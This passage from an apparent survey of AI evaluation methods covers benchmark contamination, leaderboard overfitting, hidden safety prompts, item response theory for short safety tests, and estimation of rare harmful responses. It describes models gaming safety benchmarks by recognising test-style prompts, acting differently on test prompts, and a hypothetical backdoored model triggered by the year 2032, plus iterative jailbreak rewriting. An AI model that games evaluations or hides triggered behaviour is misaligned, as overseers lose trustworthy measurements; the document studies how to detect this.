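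Variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the best is partly a real improvement, as Arena also points out. If the true scores vary by 10 points and the errors by another 10, the best of 27 variants will appear about 28 points above average, of which about 14 points are real and the rest are luck. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply had missed the main point, because when scores are unpublished, readers also can't see how many attempts a company needed.

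Even a real gain on the leaderboard may be narrow. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that this doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge.

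### Test questions in the training data

Language models can overfit to a benchmark even if no one looks at their scores, because developers train them on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recall an early warning from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

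The most careful early check concerned GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write new problems in the same style without help from language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem with conflicting answers. After further checks and an adjustment to match the size of the answers in GSM8k, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained, forming a set called GSM1k.

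The team checked more carefully than most that the new problems were as hard as those in GSM8k. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out before GSM8k or could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

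Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, so if a model solves 80% of them, its score on GSM1k alone has a standard error of 1.2 points, and a two-point gap for a single model could be chance. A gap that recurs throughout a family is stronger evidence of a real difference. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8k test problems, as they would if they had partly memorized those problems. This relationship explained about a third of the variation in ranks, so memorization was probably not the only cause.

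The best models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to reason well enough for memorization not to matter. They doubt that developers had kept the test out of the training data, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one model. Even the overfitted models had done more than memorize answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

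Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new copy of a benchmark, however carefully written, is not a random draw from the old population. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), proving inflation would require a second part of the same benchmark, drawn from the same distribution, that cannot have influenced any model's development. Benchmark designers can set such a part aside only before the benchmark becomes public.

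### Hidden prompts for safety tests

Most of this evidence is about accuracy, and safety scores may be easier to inflate. A model has to become better at recognizing objects to classify new photographs correctly, but it may be able to score well on a safety benchmark just by refusing anything worded like a benchmark prompt. That rule has a very short description, so the short-description argument gives no protection against it. A hidden set of prompts written in the same style would not expose the problem either, because the rule works just as well on them. Both safeguards cover only the distribution of the benchmark's prompts, while the danger comes from requests that look different.

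Hidden prompts can still reveal memorization, so MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, included them in its safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the first version, which has 24,000 prompts that ask for harmful content in 12 categories. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. A tenth of the practice set is public and developers can request the rest, but the official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to look for overfitting.

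This is the random split that *Benchmark Inflation* calls for. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 2.5% of the official ones, sets of this size would usually reveal the difference. With only the 1,200 public prompts, the gap would have to be more than one percentage point. MLCommons does not appear to have published such a comparison, so it is still unclear whether developers have overfitted the practice set.

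A gap would also need careful interpretation because MLCommons fine-tuned some of its graders on responses to practice prompts, so they may be more accurate on those than on responses to the official ones. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the prompts of several harm benchmarks with one another's graders, and for 8 of 13 models, changing the grader moved the results more than changing the prompts. The difference was smaller for ordinary chat models than for models whose safety training had been removed. A developer who can query the grader can also tune a model to satisfy it, and new prompts would not reveal this. MLCommons therefore keeps the details of its graders secret.

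A static set of prompts is also a poor measure of how a model holds up against determined attackers. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval rewrote prompts step by step in response to a model's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

Prompts are hard to keep hidden because an evaluator who tests a company's model through its usual interface sends the company every prompt. The alternative was to obtain a copy of the model, which companies rarely allow. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a method that avoids both problems (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model runs on the prompts inside a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes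 a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, decrypted and graded the answers.

The pilot showed that the procedure works, but Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot doesn't provide a measurement of the gap either. Evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they could not inspect all the code that ran the model, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the right software.

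Encryption prevents memorization, but a developer could still send 27 variants through the enclave and publish the best result. A ladder would limit the damage but reduce precision. Suppose a developer tests up to 50 versions on 12,000 hidden prompts, learns only whether each one is the safest so far, and stops at the seventh improvement, which gives 12 unsafe responses. That rate of 0.1% is the threshold for AILuminate's top grade. The tighter version of the bound by Bertran and colleagues then puts the true rate at no more than about 0.43%. The same method gives a limit of 0.20% for a single model tested once.

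## Eight safety benchmarks reduced to a few dozen prompts

Most models respond in the same way to many of the prompts in a safety benchmark, so an evaluator who knew which prompts distinguish models could skip the rest. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the responses of 192 models to look for these distinguishing prompts in eight benchmarks. Three tests of 25 prompts each came close to reproducing results from more than 5,000 prompts, and about ten prompts were enough for some single benchmarks. These short tests lack the guarantee of a random sample because they rely on patterns in how earlier models responded.

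Five of the benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) reward a model for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful and rewards answering them. Health-ORSC tests for harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness. Each model responded once to each prompt, and each benchmark's own grader labelled the response 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards. The researchers started with 5,255 prompts and kept 5,067, dropping those that had no valid responses or got the same label for every model.

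### Difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory* comes from the design of exams for people. It assumes that every test-taker has an ability that nobody can observe directly, and that every question has fixed characteristics that determine how people of each ability will do on it. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ responds safely to a prompt is

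$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The prompt's *difficulty* $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. Its *discrimination* $a$ is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes $b$. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the table of labels. "Ability" means whatever tendency the benchmark rewards, so a model that refuses less has higher ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

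For example, one prompt might bluntly ask for help with a crime ($a=1$, $b=-2$), and another might disguise the same request as a scene in a novel ($a=2$, $b=1$). A lax model might have an ability of −1 and a careful one an ability of 1, where the average model is at 0.

| | Lax model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe response to the blunt request | 73% | 95% |
| Chance of a safe response to the disguised request | 2% | 50% |
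| Information from the blunt request | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Information from the disguised request | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The last two rows give the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one response narrows down a model's ability:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

A prompt is most informative when it discriminates well and the response is hard to predict. For the careful model, the disguised request is 22 times as informative as the blunt one. For the lax model, the blunt request is almost three times as informative as the disguised one, because that model nearly always fails the disguised one.

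The information from each prompt adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For the careful model, the standard error would be 0.2 with 25 prompts as informative as the disguised request, but 0.94 with 25 like the blunt request, which is about as large as the spread of abilities among all the models.

An evaluator can use information to build one fixed test, with prompts that are informative across the range of known models. She can also choose prompts separately for each model, which is *adaptive item selection*:

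1. Start with an estimated ability of 0.
2. Give the model the unused prompt with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Grade the response and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the planned number of prompts is used up.

In the example, the disguised request comes first because it gives more information at an estimate of 0 (0.42 against 0.10). A safe response raises the estimate to 1.0. An unsafe one lowers it only to about −0.17, because an average model would fail this prompt 88% of the time.

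Searching thousands of prompts for the most discriminating ones also picks some that looked good by chance. To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and chose the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these prompts kept only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values, much as a hierarchical model does, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

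### Three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete data, they then looked for a smaller number of underlying quantities, or *latent factors*, that could account for the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%.

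*Refusal strictness* links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures the same tendency in reverse. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. *Truthfulness* links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. *Contextual harm* links AdvBench with Health-ORSC.

The evidence for the third factor is weaker. Some statistical criteria indicate two factors and others three, and the researchers consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks whose graders search for set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect how the graders work.

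The first factor is a reason not to average all eight scores. A model that refused everything would do very well on the refusal benchmarks and very badly on OR-Bench-Hard, and the average would hide both facts. The average is also harder to estimate from a short test. With 25 random prompts, the estimated ranking of models by average score had a correlation of 0.65 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of selecting prompts achieved.

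### What selection saves

To test the short versions, the researchers repeatedly set aside a random quarter of the models, selected prompts using the rest, and predicted the full scores of the models they had set aside. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in percentage points of the full score, for their fixed tests and for random sets of 25 prompts that went through the same prediction step.

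| Factor | Error, selected prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The selected prompts did better every time, though only barely for contextual harm. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, about 104 random prompts would match these 75 selected ones. Most of the reduction from 5,067 prompts therefore comes from accepting an error of several points, and only a small part from choosing the prompts well.

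Adaptive selection helped most in very short tests. With about ten prompts, or 1–3% of each full benchmark, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts. With 25 prompts, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found even larger differences between benchmarks. They took the adaptive prompt selection that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used for capability tests and applied it to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively selected prompts out of 5,694 produced a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. With about 50 prompts, random selection did as well as adaptive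 selection.

On HarmBench, they found that adaptive selection had no advantage over random prompts. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts were enough to reach a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 after 3,000. The HarmBench result seems to conflict with that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and different sets of HarmBench prompts. They also used different measures, since one measured rankings and the other measured errors in scores.

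Rankings are easier to recover than scores because models that answer the same prompts share much of their sampling error. This helps random subsets rank models well, although *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) points out that their results are unstable from one draw to the next.

### Adaptive selection is not adaptive reuse

Adaptive item selection changes the prompts to estimate one thing, a single model's ability. The evaluator fixes the graders, the prompts' characteristics and the selection rule before the test begins. In adaptive reuse, the evaluator keeps the same prompts but changes the question or the model in response to earlier results.

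Selecting prompts based on a model's own earlier responses does not bias the estimate the way adaptive reuse does, provided the fitted formula is right, because the selection rule uses only responses that the estimate already takes into account. But the raw share of safe responses no longer measures how safe a model is. The test gives each model prompts near its own level, so a careful model and a lax one may both respond safely about half the time.

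The two can also occur together, as when a developer retrains a model after an adaptive test and retests it on the same prompts. A fixed test of 25 prompts is especially vulnerable to reuse because a developer could tune a model to all of them.

### Where the saving comes from

The guarantee for a random sample comes from the evaluator drawing the prompts at random, so it holds for any model. With 25 random prompts and one question, the error is at most 27 points with 95% probability. The 4.7-point error for refusal strictness is much smaller, but it is an average over models similar to those used to select the prompts.

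The method of an earlier project shows how much such tests rely on other models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated accuracy on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 exam questions, from 100 selected questions, with an average error of about two points. One of their estimates uses a new model's responses to find its ability, then uses that ability to predict its responses to all the questions it never saw. With $n$ of $N$ questions asked, the estimated score is

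$$\frac{n}{N}\times(\text{share correct}) + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times(\text{average predicted probability for the rest})$$

When the model answers 100 of 14,000 questions, its actual responses directly make up 0.7% of this estimate, and predictions make up the rest. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that the estimate gets worse if the fitted formula describes the new model poorly. Their best version adds a second estimate that weights each selected question by how many similar questions it represents.

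In 2025, Kipnis and colleagues introduced metabench, which combines several capability benchmarks. It sorts models by ability into equal groups and picks the most informative question for each group. Voudouris, one of its designers, also worked on the 2026 safety study. Both projects cut their benchmarks to 1–3% of the original questions.

All these methods save prompts because models differ in only a few ways. Similarly, certain low-dimensional quantum properties can be estimated from only on the order of $\log M$ copies of a state, even when the questions are adaptive. The quantum result is proved for every state, but the pattern among AI models has only been observed in the models tested so far.

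A new model could fail in a way that earlier models did not, and the selected prompts could miss it. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts are written as poems, and earlier models treated poems like any other text. Nothing in the selection method would ensure that poems are included, so a set of 25 prompts might contain none. If a new model refuses every harmful request except those written as poems, it would fail 10% of the benchmark but get a perfect score on a set without poems. A random set of 25 would include at least one poem 93% of the time.

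Even a perfectly reconstructed benchmark score would not estimate how often a model misbehaves in deployment, because people wrote or collected the 5,067 prompts to test particular behaviours rather than sampling them from what users ask. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also warn that the same prompts may not remain informative for future models.

A selected set is also less useful for new questions. The chatbot evaluator could learn about flattery from responses to her 10,000 random prompts, but she would learn almost nothing about it from responses to 25 prompts selected for refusal strictness. Selected sets do have a second use in auditing. If a model's pattern of responses fits no level of ability, the model may be behaving differently on some test prompts. This check detected at least 80% of the cases in which researchers had instructed a model to behave this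 way.

### One score for several behaviours

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability per benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using HELM Safety, a public leaderboard with four datasets that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92–94% of the time, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, 81 models passed an average of 67% of the prompts.

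The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different versions of the theory predicted them. They measured this by log-loss, which is lower when a version gives higher probabilities to the actual responses. The best version with one ability scored 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text scored 0.258.

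The copyright prompts explain part of the difference, because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorized it. Without them, adding a second ability reduced log-loss only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278. This matters for the short tests because the HarmBench set used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues seems to exclude the copyright prompts. One ability is therefore a better approximation for their set than for the full benchmark, though still not exact.

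A single score can also distort comparisons between companies. Among models with the same estimated overall ability, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed significantly on 13 of the 398 prompts. Matching models separately on the three kinds of request left only one such difference. This is weak evidence about either company, because the sample included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, many of them closely related. But it suggests that two models can reach the same score in different ways, in which case a short test might misjudge one of them.

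Item response theory can separate models whose raw scores are nearly equal, but these finer distinctions may be unreliable. On a set of 1,000 prompts written by people trying to elicit harm, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, with estimated abilities from about 1.2 to 6.1. A model that scored 99.9% gave only one unsafe response, so a single grading error could greatly change its estimated ability.

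### Models stronger than any tested before

Evaluators most need a test for new models, which are often more capable than any earlier ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from a few questions, on 19 benchmarks scored by accuracy. In one experiment, they fitted the methods on a random three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. In another, they fitted the methods on the weaker half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for three of the methods.

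| Method | 50 questions, similar models | 50 questions, stronger models | 200 questions, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

For similar models, a regression that predicts the full score from responses to random questions beat most methods that select questions carefully. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning how responses relate to the full score matters more than choosing the questions. But the regression failed badly for stronger models, and asking four times as many questions hardly helped. The plain average was about as accurate for stronger models as for similar ones, because it uses no information from other models.

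The criticism is strongest against regression, because item response theory held up much better. For stronger models, item response theory had lost its advantage with 50 questions but was nearly as accurate as the plain average, and with 200 it was clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues also write that a random sample twice as large beats every other method even for similar models, but their averages do not support this. The error averaged 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.7 points for the best method with 50.

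Neither safety study includes a comparable test. Both set models aside at random, so a held-out model usually had close relatives among the models used for fitting. For example, 36 of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came from Alibaba's Qwen series. Their method also ends with a regression, but its only two inputs are the short-test score and the estimated ability. It may therefore be more robust than a regression with 50 inputs, but they did not test it on models safer or more capable than all those used to fit it.

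Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) come closest to a reply in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They agree that regression is important but find that careful selection of questions also helps. Their method picks questions that reveal a lot about the full score and little about one another, then fits a regression that can use pairs of responses as well as single ones. With data from at least 30 earlier models, it beat the other methods, including regression on random questions, on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. It usually stayed ahead when they left whole families of models out of the fitting.

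However, Bowyer and colleagues confirm the criticism for stronger models. They advise against using their short tests on models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such a model may pass or fail every selected question. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new prompts for such a model, making them harder until they match its level, and using a panel of reference models to place them on the existing scale. This extends the test's range, but the estimate of the new model's ability still assumes that the same prompts are hard for it as for the reference models.

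A method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, uses earlier models without relying on them to be similar. The evaluator asks a random sample of questions and uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's response to every question in the benchmark. She then corrects the average prediction by the average error on the sample:

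$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction on all questions} + \text{average of (actual} - \text{predicted) on the sample}$$

Suppose a new model is predicted to respond safely to 90% of all the prompts in a safety benchmark. On the random sample, the predictions average 92%, but the model responds safely to only 70%. Subtracting this 22-point error from 90% gives an estimate of 68%. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, and the correction removes most of the bias from bad ones.

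For stronger models, this method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The gain was modest, with average error about 13% lower with 50 questions and only 2% lower with 200.

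## Harmful responses too rare for a random sample

A model that refuses a harmful request may comply if someone sends the same request often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each of them once, picking the most likely word at every step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

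| Model | Harmful response in one attempt | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of responses sampled per request also affects which model looks safer. With few responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 the order reversed.

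If each response to a request has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts is 63%. Likewise, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of requests. In this study, the grader flagged responses to 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally likely on every request, its false-alarm rate for that model is at most about one in 50,000. False alarms therefore probably explain little of the 74% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B, unless that model's refusals are harder to grade.

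In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows repeated testing from engineers who stress electronics to the point of failure. Broadwater ran about 90 safety prompts three times each at the most predictable setting, then sampled the same prompts more times each at several settings, some more random. Models with similar scores in the first test could have quite different failure rates in the second. Gibberish also counted as a failure, so a higher rate did not necessarily mean a more dangerous model.

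### Error as a share of the rate

For rates this low, a guess of zero would meet a guarantee of two percentage points, so the evaluator needs an error that is small compared with the rate itself. For a small rate $p$ and $N$ random prompts, the standard error divided by the rate is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

If a model responds harmfully to a fraction $p$ of prompts, a random sample of $N$ prompts will contain $Np$ cases on average. A researcher needs an average of 25 cases for the standard error to be 20% of the true rate. That takes about 250,000 prompts at a rate of 10 per 100,000, and 25 million at a rate of one in a million. If she finds no cases, the rule of three gives her an upper limit on the rate but no estimate of it.

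Adding more rare behaviours to the list still costs little. Chernoff's inequality limits the chance that an estimate misses by more than a fraction $r$ of the true rate to $2\exp(-r^2Np/3)$, for $r$ up to 1. With the union bound, the number of prompts for $M$ behaviours that each have a rate of at least $p$ is

$$N = \frac{3\ln(2M/d)}{r^2p}$$

where $d$ is again the chance that any estimate misses. To estimate one rate of 10 per 100,000 to within half its value, with 95% probability, she needs about 440,000 prompts. For forty such rates she needs about 890,000, and for a thousand about 1.3 million. The logarithm survives, but the whole cost is now divided by $p$, so behaviours ten times rarer take ten times as many prompts.

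### Rare responses and rare prompts

Suppose two models each misbehave in one response in a million. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving on every prompt. The second always misbehaves on one prompt in a million and never on the others. A plain random sample can't distinguish these models, but they need different tests. An evaluator can eventually expose the first model by repeating any prompt often enough. Repeating an ordinary prompt will never expose the second, so she has to find a prompt that triggers the misbehaviour.

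Finding an input that triggers a rare harmful response may be very hard. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about work at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on old news articles might not trigger the bad behaviour, because other details would show that the articles were old. An even harder case involves a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If a model misbehaved only when its input hashed to a long string of zeros, a search might never find such an input.

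Last month's traffic contains no genuine prompts from 2032, so a larger sample of it would not find any. Williams and colleagues describe a similar limit of OpenAI's simulated deployment.

The two kinds of rarity can overlap, because a response that is rare for one wording may be common for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of their requests in 25 ordinary ways each. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully to the original wording of a request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance for the worst of the 25 rewrites.

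The worst of 25 estimates is partly due to chance, so 100 new responses were drawn to each of 100 original requests and to the worst rewrite of each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. The differences between wordings are therefore real, and a rate measured on one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

### Sampling where the harm is likely

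An evaluator who knows roughly where a harm occurs can sample there more often and correct for it afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a prompt $x$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ its probability in her tilted sample. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The true rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The ratio $w = P/Q$ is the *importance weight*. She draws prompts from $Q$, counts each harmful case as $w$ instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of prompts drawn. This estimate is correct on average if every prompt that could lead to harm has some chance of being drawn.

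The cost depends on the average square of a single weighted result, $S = \mathbb{E}_Q[w^2h]$, which plays the part of the squared shadow norm in physics. For a standard error of $r$ times the true rate, she needs

$$N = \frac{S/p^2 - 1}{r^2}$$

In a plain sample every weight is 1, so $S = p$, and the formula again gives about 250,000 prompts for a rate of 10 per 100,000.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about a medicine's dose, and the model gives dangerous advice on 5% of these and never on anything else. The overall rate is 5 per 100,000, so a plain random sample would need about 500,000 prompts. An evaluator instead draws half of her prompts at random from the dosage questions and half from ordinary traffic.

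Dosage questions are now about 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each has a weight of about 0.002. About 2.5% of the responses in her sample are harmful, and $0.025 \times 0.002$ gives the correct rate of 0.00005. $S$ is $0.025 \times 0.002^2$, which is 40 times $p^2$, so she needs only $39 \times 25 = 975$ prompts. She has to know what share of real traffic is dosage questions, which she can estimate by running a classifier on stored prompts, without running the model.

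Drawing too much of the sample from one kind of prompt makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose she takes 999 of every 1,000 prompts from dosage questions, and the model also gives dangerous advice on one in 100,000 other prompts. Each of the other prompts in her sample then has a weight of about 1,000. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include no harmful responses to these other prompts, so her estimate would usually be about a sixth too low. The standard error she calculated from the sample would not reflect this bias. If the sample did include such a response, her estimate would jump to about 100%.

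### A deliberately unsafe version of the model

Importance weights also work for rare responses to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues draw responses from a less safe version of the model, $q$, and weight them by how much more or less likely they are under the original model. From $k$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to a request $c$, the estimated chance of harm is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}\,h(y_i)$$

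To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. They then partly remove the difference while the model runs, which makes it refuse less often.

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. If every token in a 200-token response were 5% more likely under the unsafe version, the response would be about 17,000 times more likely. Angell and colleagues can limit this build-up by using the unsafe version only for the start of a response and then switching to the original model, or by blending the two models' probabilities for each token. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the change, the switching point and the blend.

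With 1,000 responses per request, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses overall, and about 500 for harms with a probability of around one in 10,000. In tests on 20 ordinary prompts for flattery and 20 for invented facts, the reduction was also largest when the behaviour was rarest.

However, plain sampling can't confirm the lowest estimates. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain responses were harmful, but some published estimates are far below one in 10,000, including five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Such an estimate will usually be too low if the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely reproduces. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

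### Many rare harms in one sample

Oversampling prompts about one harm makes the sample less useful for measuring others. If 99% of the evaluator's 10,000 prompts were dosage questions, only about 100 ordinary prompts would remain for measuring flattery. At a flattery rate of 7%, the standard error would rise from 0.26 percentage points to about 2.6.

A mixture limits the damage. She draws a share $\alpha$ of her prompts from ordinary traffic and divides the rest equally among $K$ tilted distributions, one for each harm:

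$$Q = \alpha P + \frac{1-\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_k$$

Since $Q$ is never less than $\alpha P$, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. If half the sample is ordinary traffic, the largest possible weight is 2. Estimating even a behaviour she never thought of then takes at most about twice as many prompts as it would with a plain sample.

Splitting the sample among several tilted distributions leaves less of it for each one, so for any one harm, $S$ can be up to $K/(1-\alpha)$ times as large as in a sample devoted to that harm. The table assumes that each harm resembles the dosage example, with its own type of prompt that makes up one in 1,000 of all traffic, and that she wants a standard error of 20% of every rate.

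| Rare harms | Plain sample | Separate tilted samples | Mixture, half ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 475 | about 970 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 4,750 | about 9,900 |
| 40 | 500,000 | 19,000 | about 38,000 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 47,500 | about 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 475,000 | about 500,000 |

A plain sample needs the same number of prompts in every row because each prompt counts towards every harm. The number the mixture needs grows almost in proportion to the number of harms, until there are a thousand types of prompt. Those types make up all the traffic, so the mixture can no longer favour them over other prompts. For forty harms, the mixture still needs only one-thirteenth as many prompts as a plain sample, and about 19,000 of them are ordinary traffic that she can also use to measure common behaviours.

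Angell and colleagues blend two models token by token, which gives a weaker limit on the weights. With an even blend, the weight is at most 2 for one token but can reach 1,024 after ten. Choosing one model at random to write the whole response, and calculating the weights from the combined distribution, would keep the limit at 2.

Large weights also weaken formal guarantees. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They want this prediction to be a lower limit that holds for, say, 90% of new prompts. To check it with a fixed amount of sampling, they decide partly at random how long to keep sampling each prompt, and give more weight to prompts that had a smaller chance of being sampled for long enough. They cap the weights to keep the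 guarantee close to 90%. By their formula, with 10,000 prompts for checking and 95% confidence, it can fall short by about 5 percentage points if every weight is 1, and by about 25 points if weights can reach 10.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A company's model may answer a million times as many prompts as the company can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast from a small sample how likely the worst of those prompts is to produce a harmful response. They measure this chance for each sampled prompt, even if it is tiny, and then look at how the highest chance rises as the sample grows.

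Let $Q_n$ be the chance of harm that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for large $n$ a particular transformation of $Q_n$ should lie on a straight line:

$$-\ln(-\ln Q_n) = A + B\ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit $A$ and $B$ to the ten highest chances in the sample and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing harm, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on the extended line it shrinks by another quarter each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast is therefore $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

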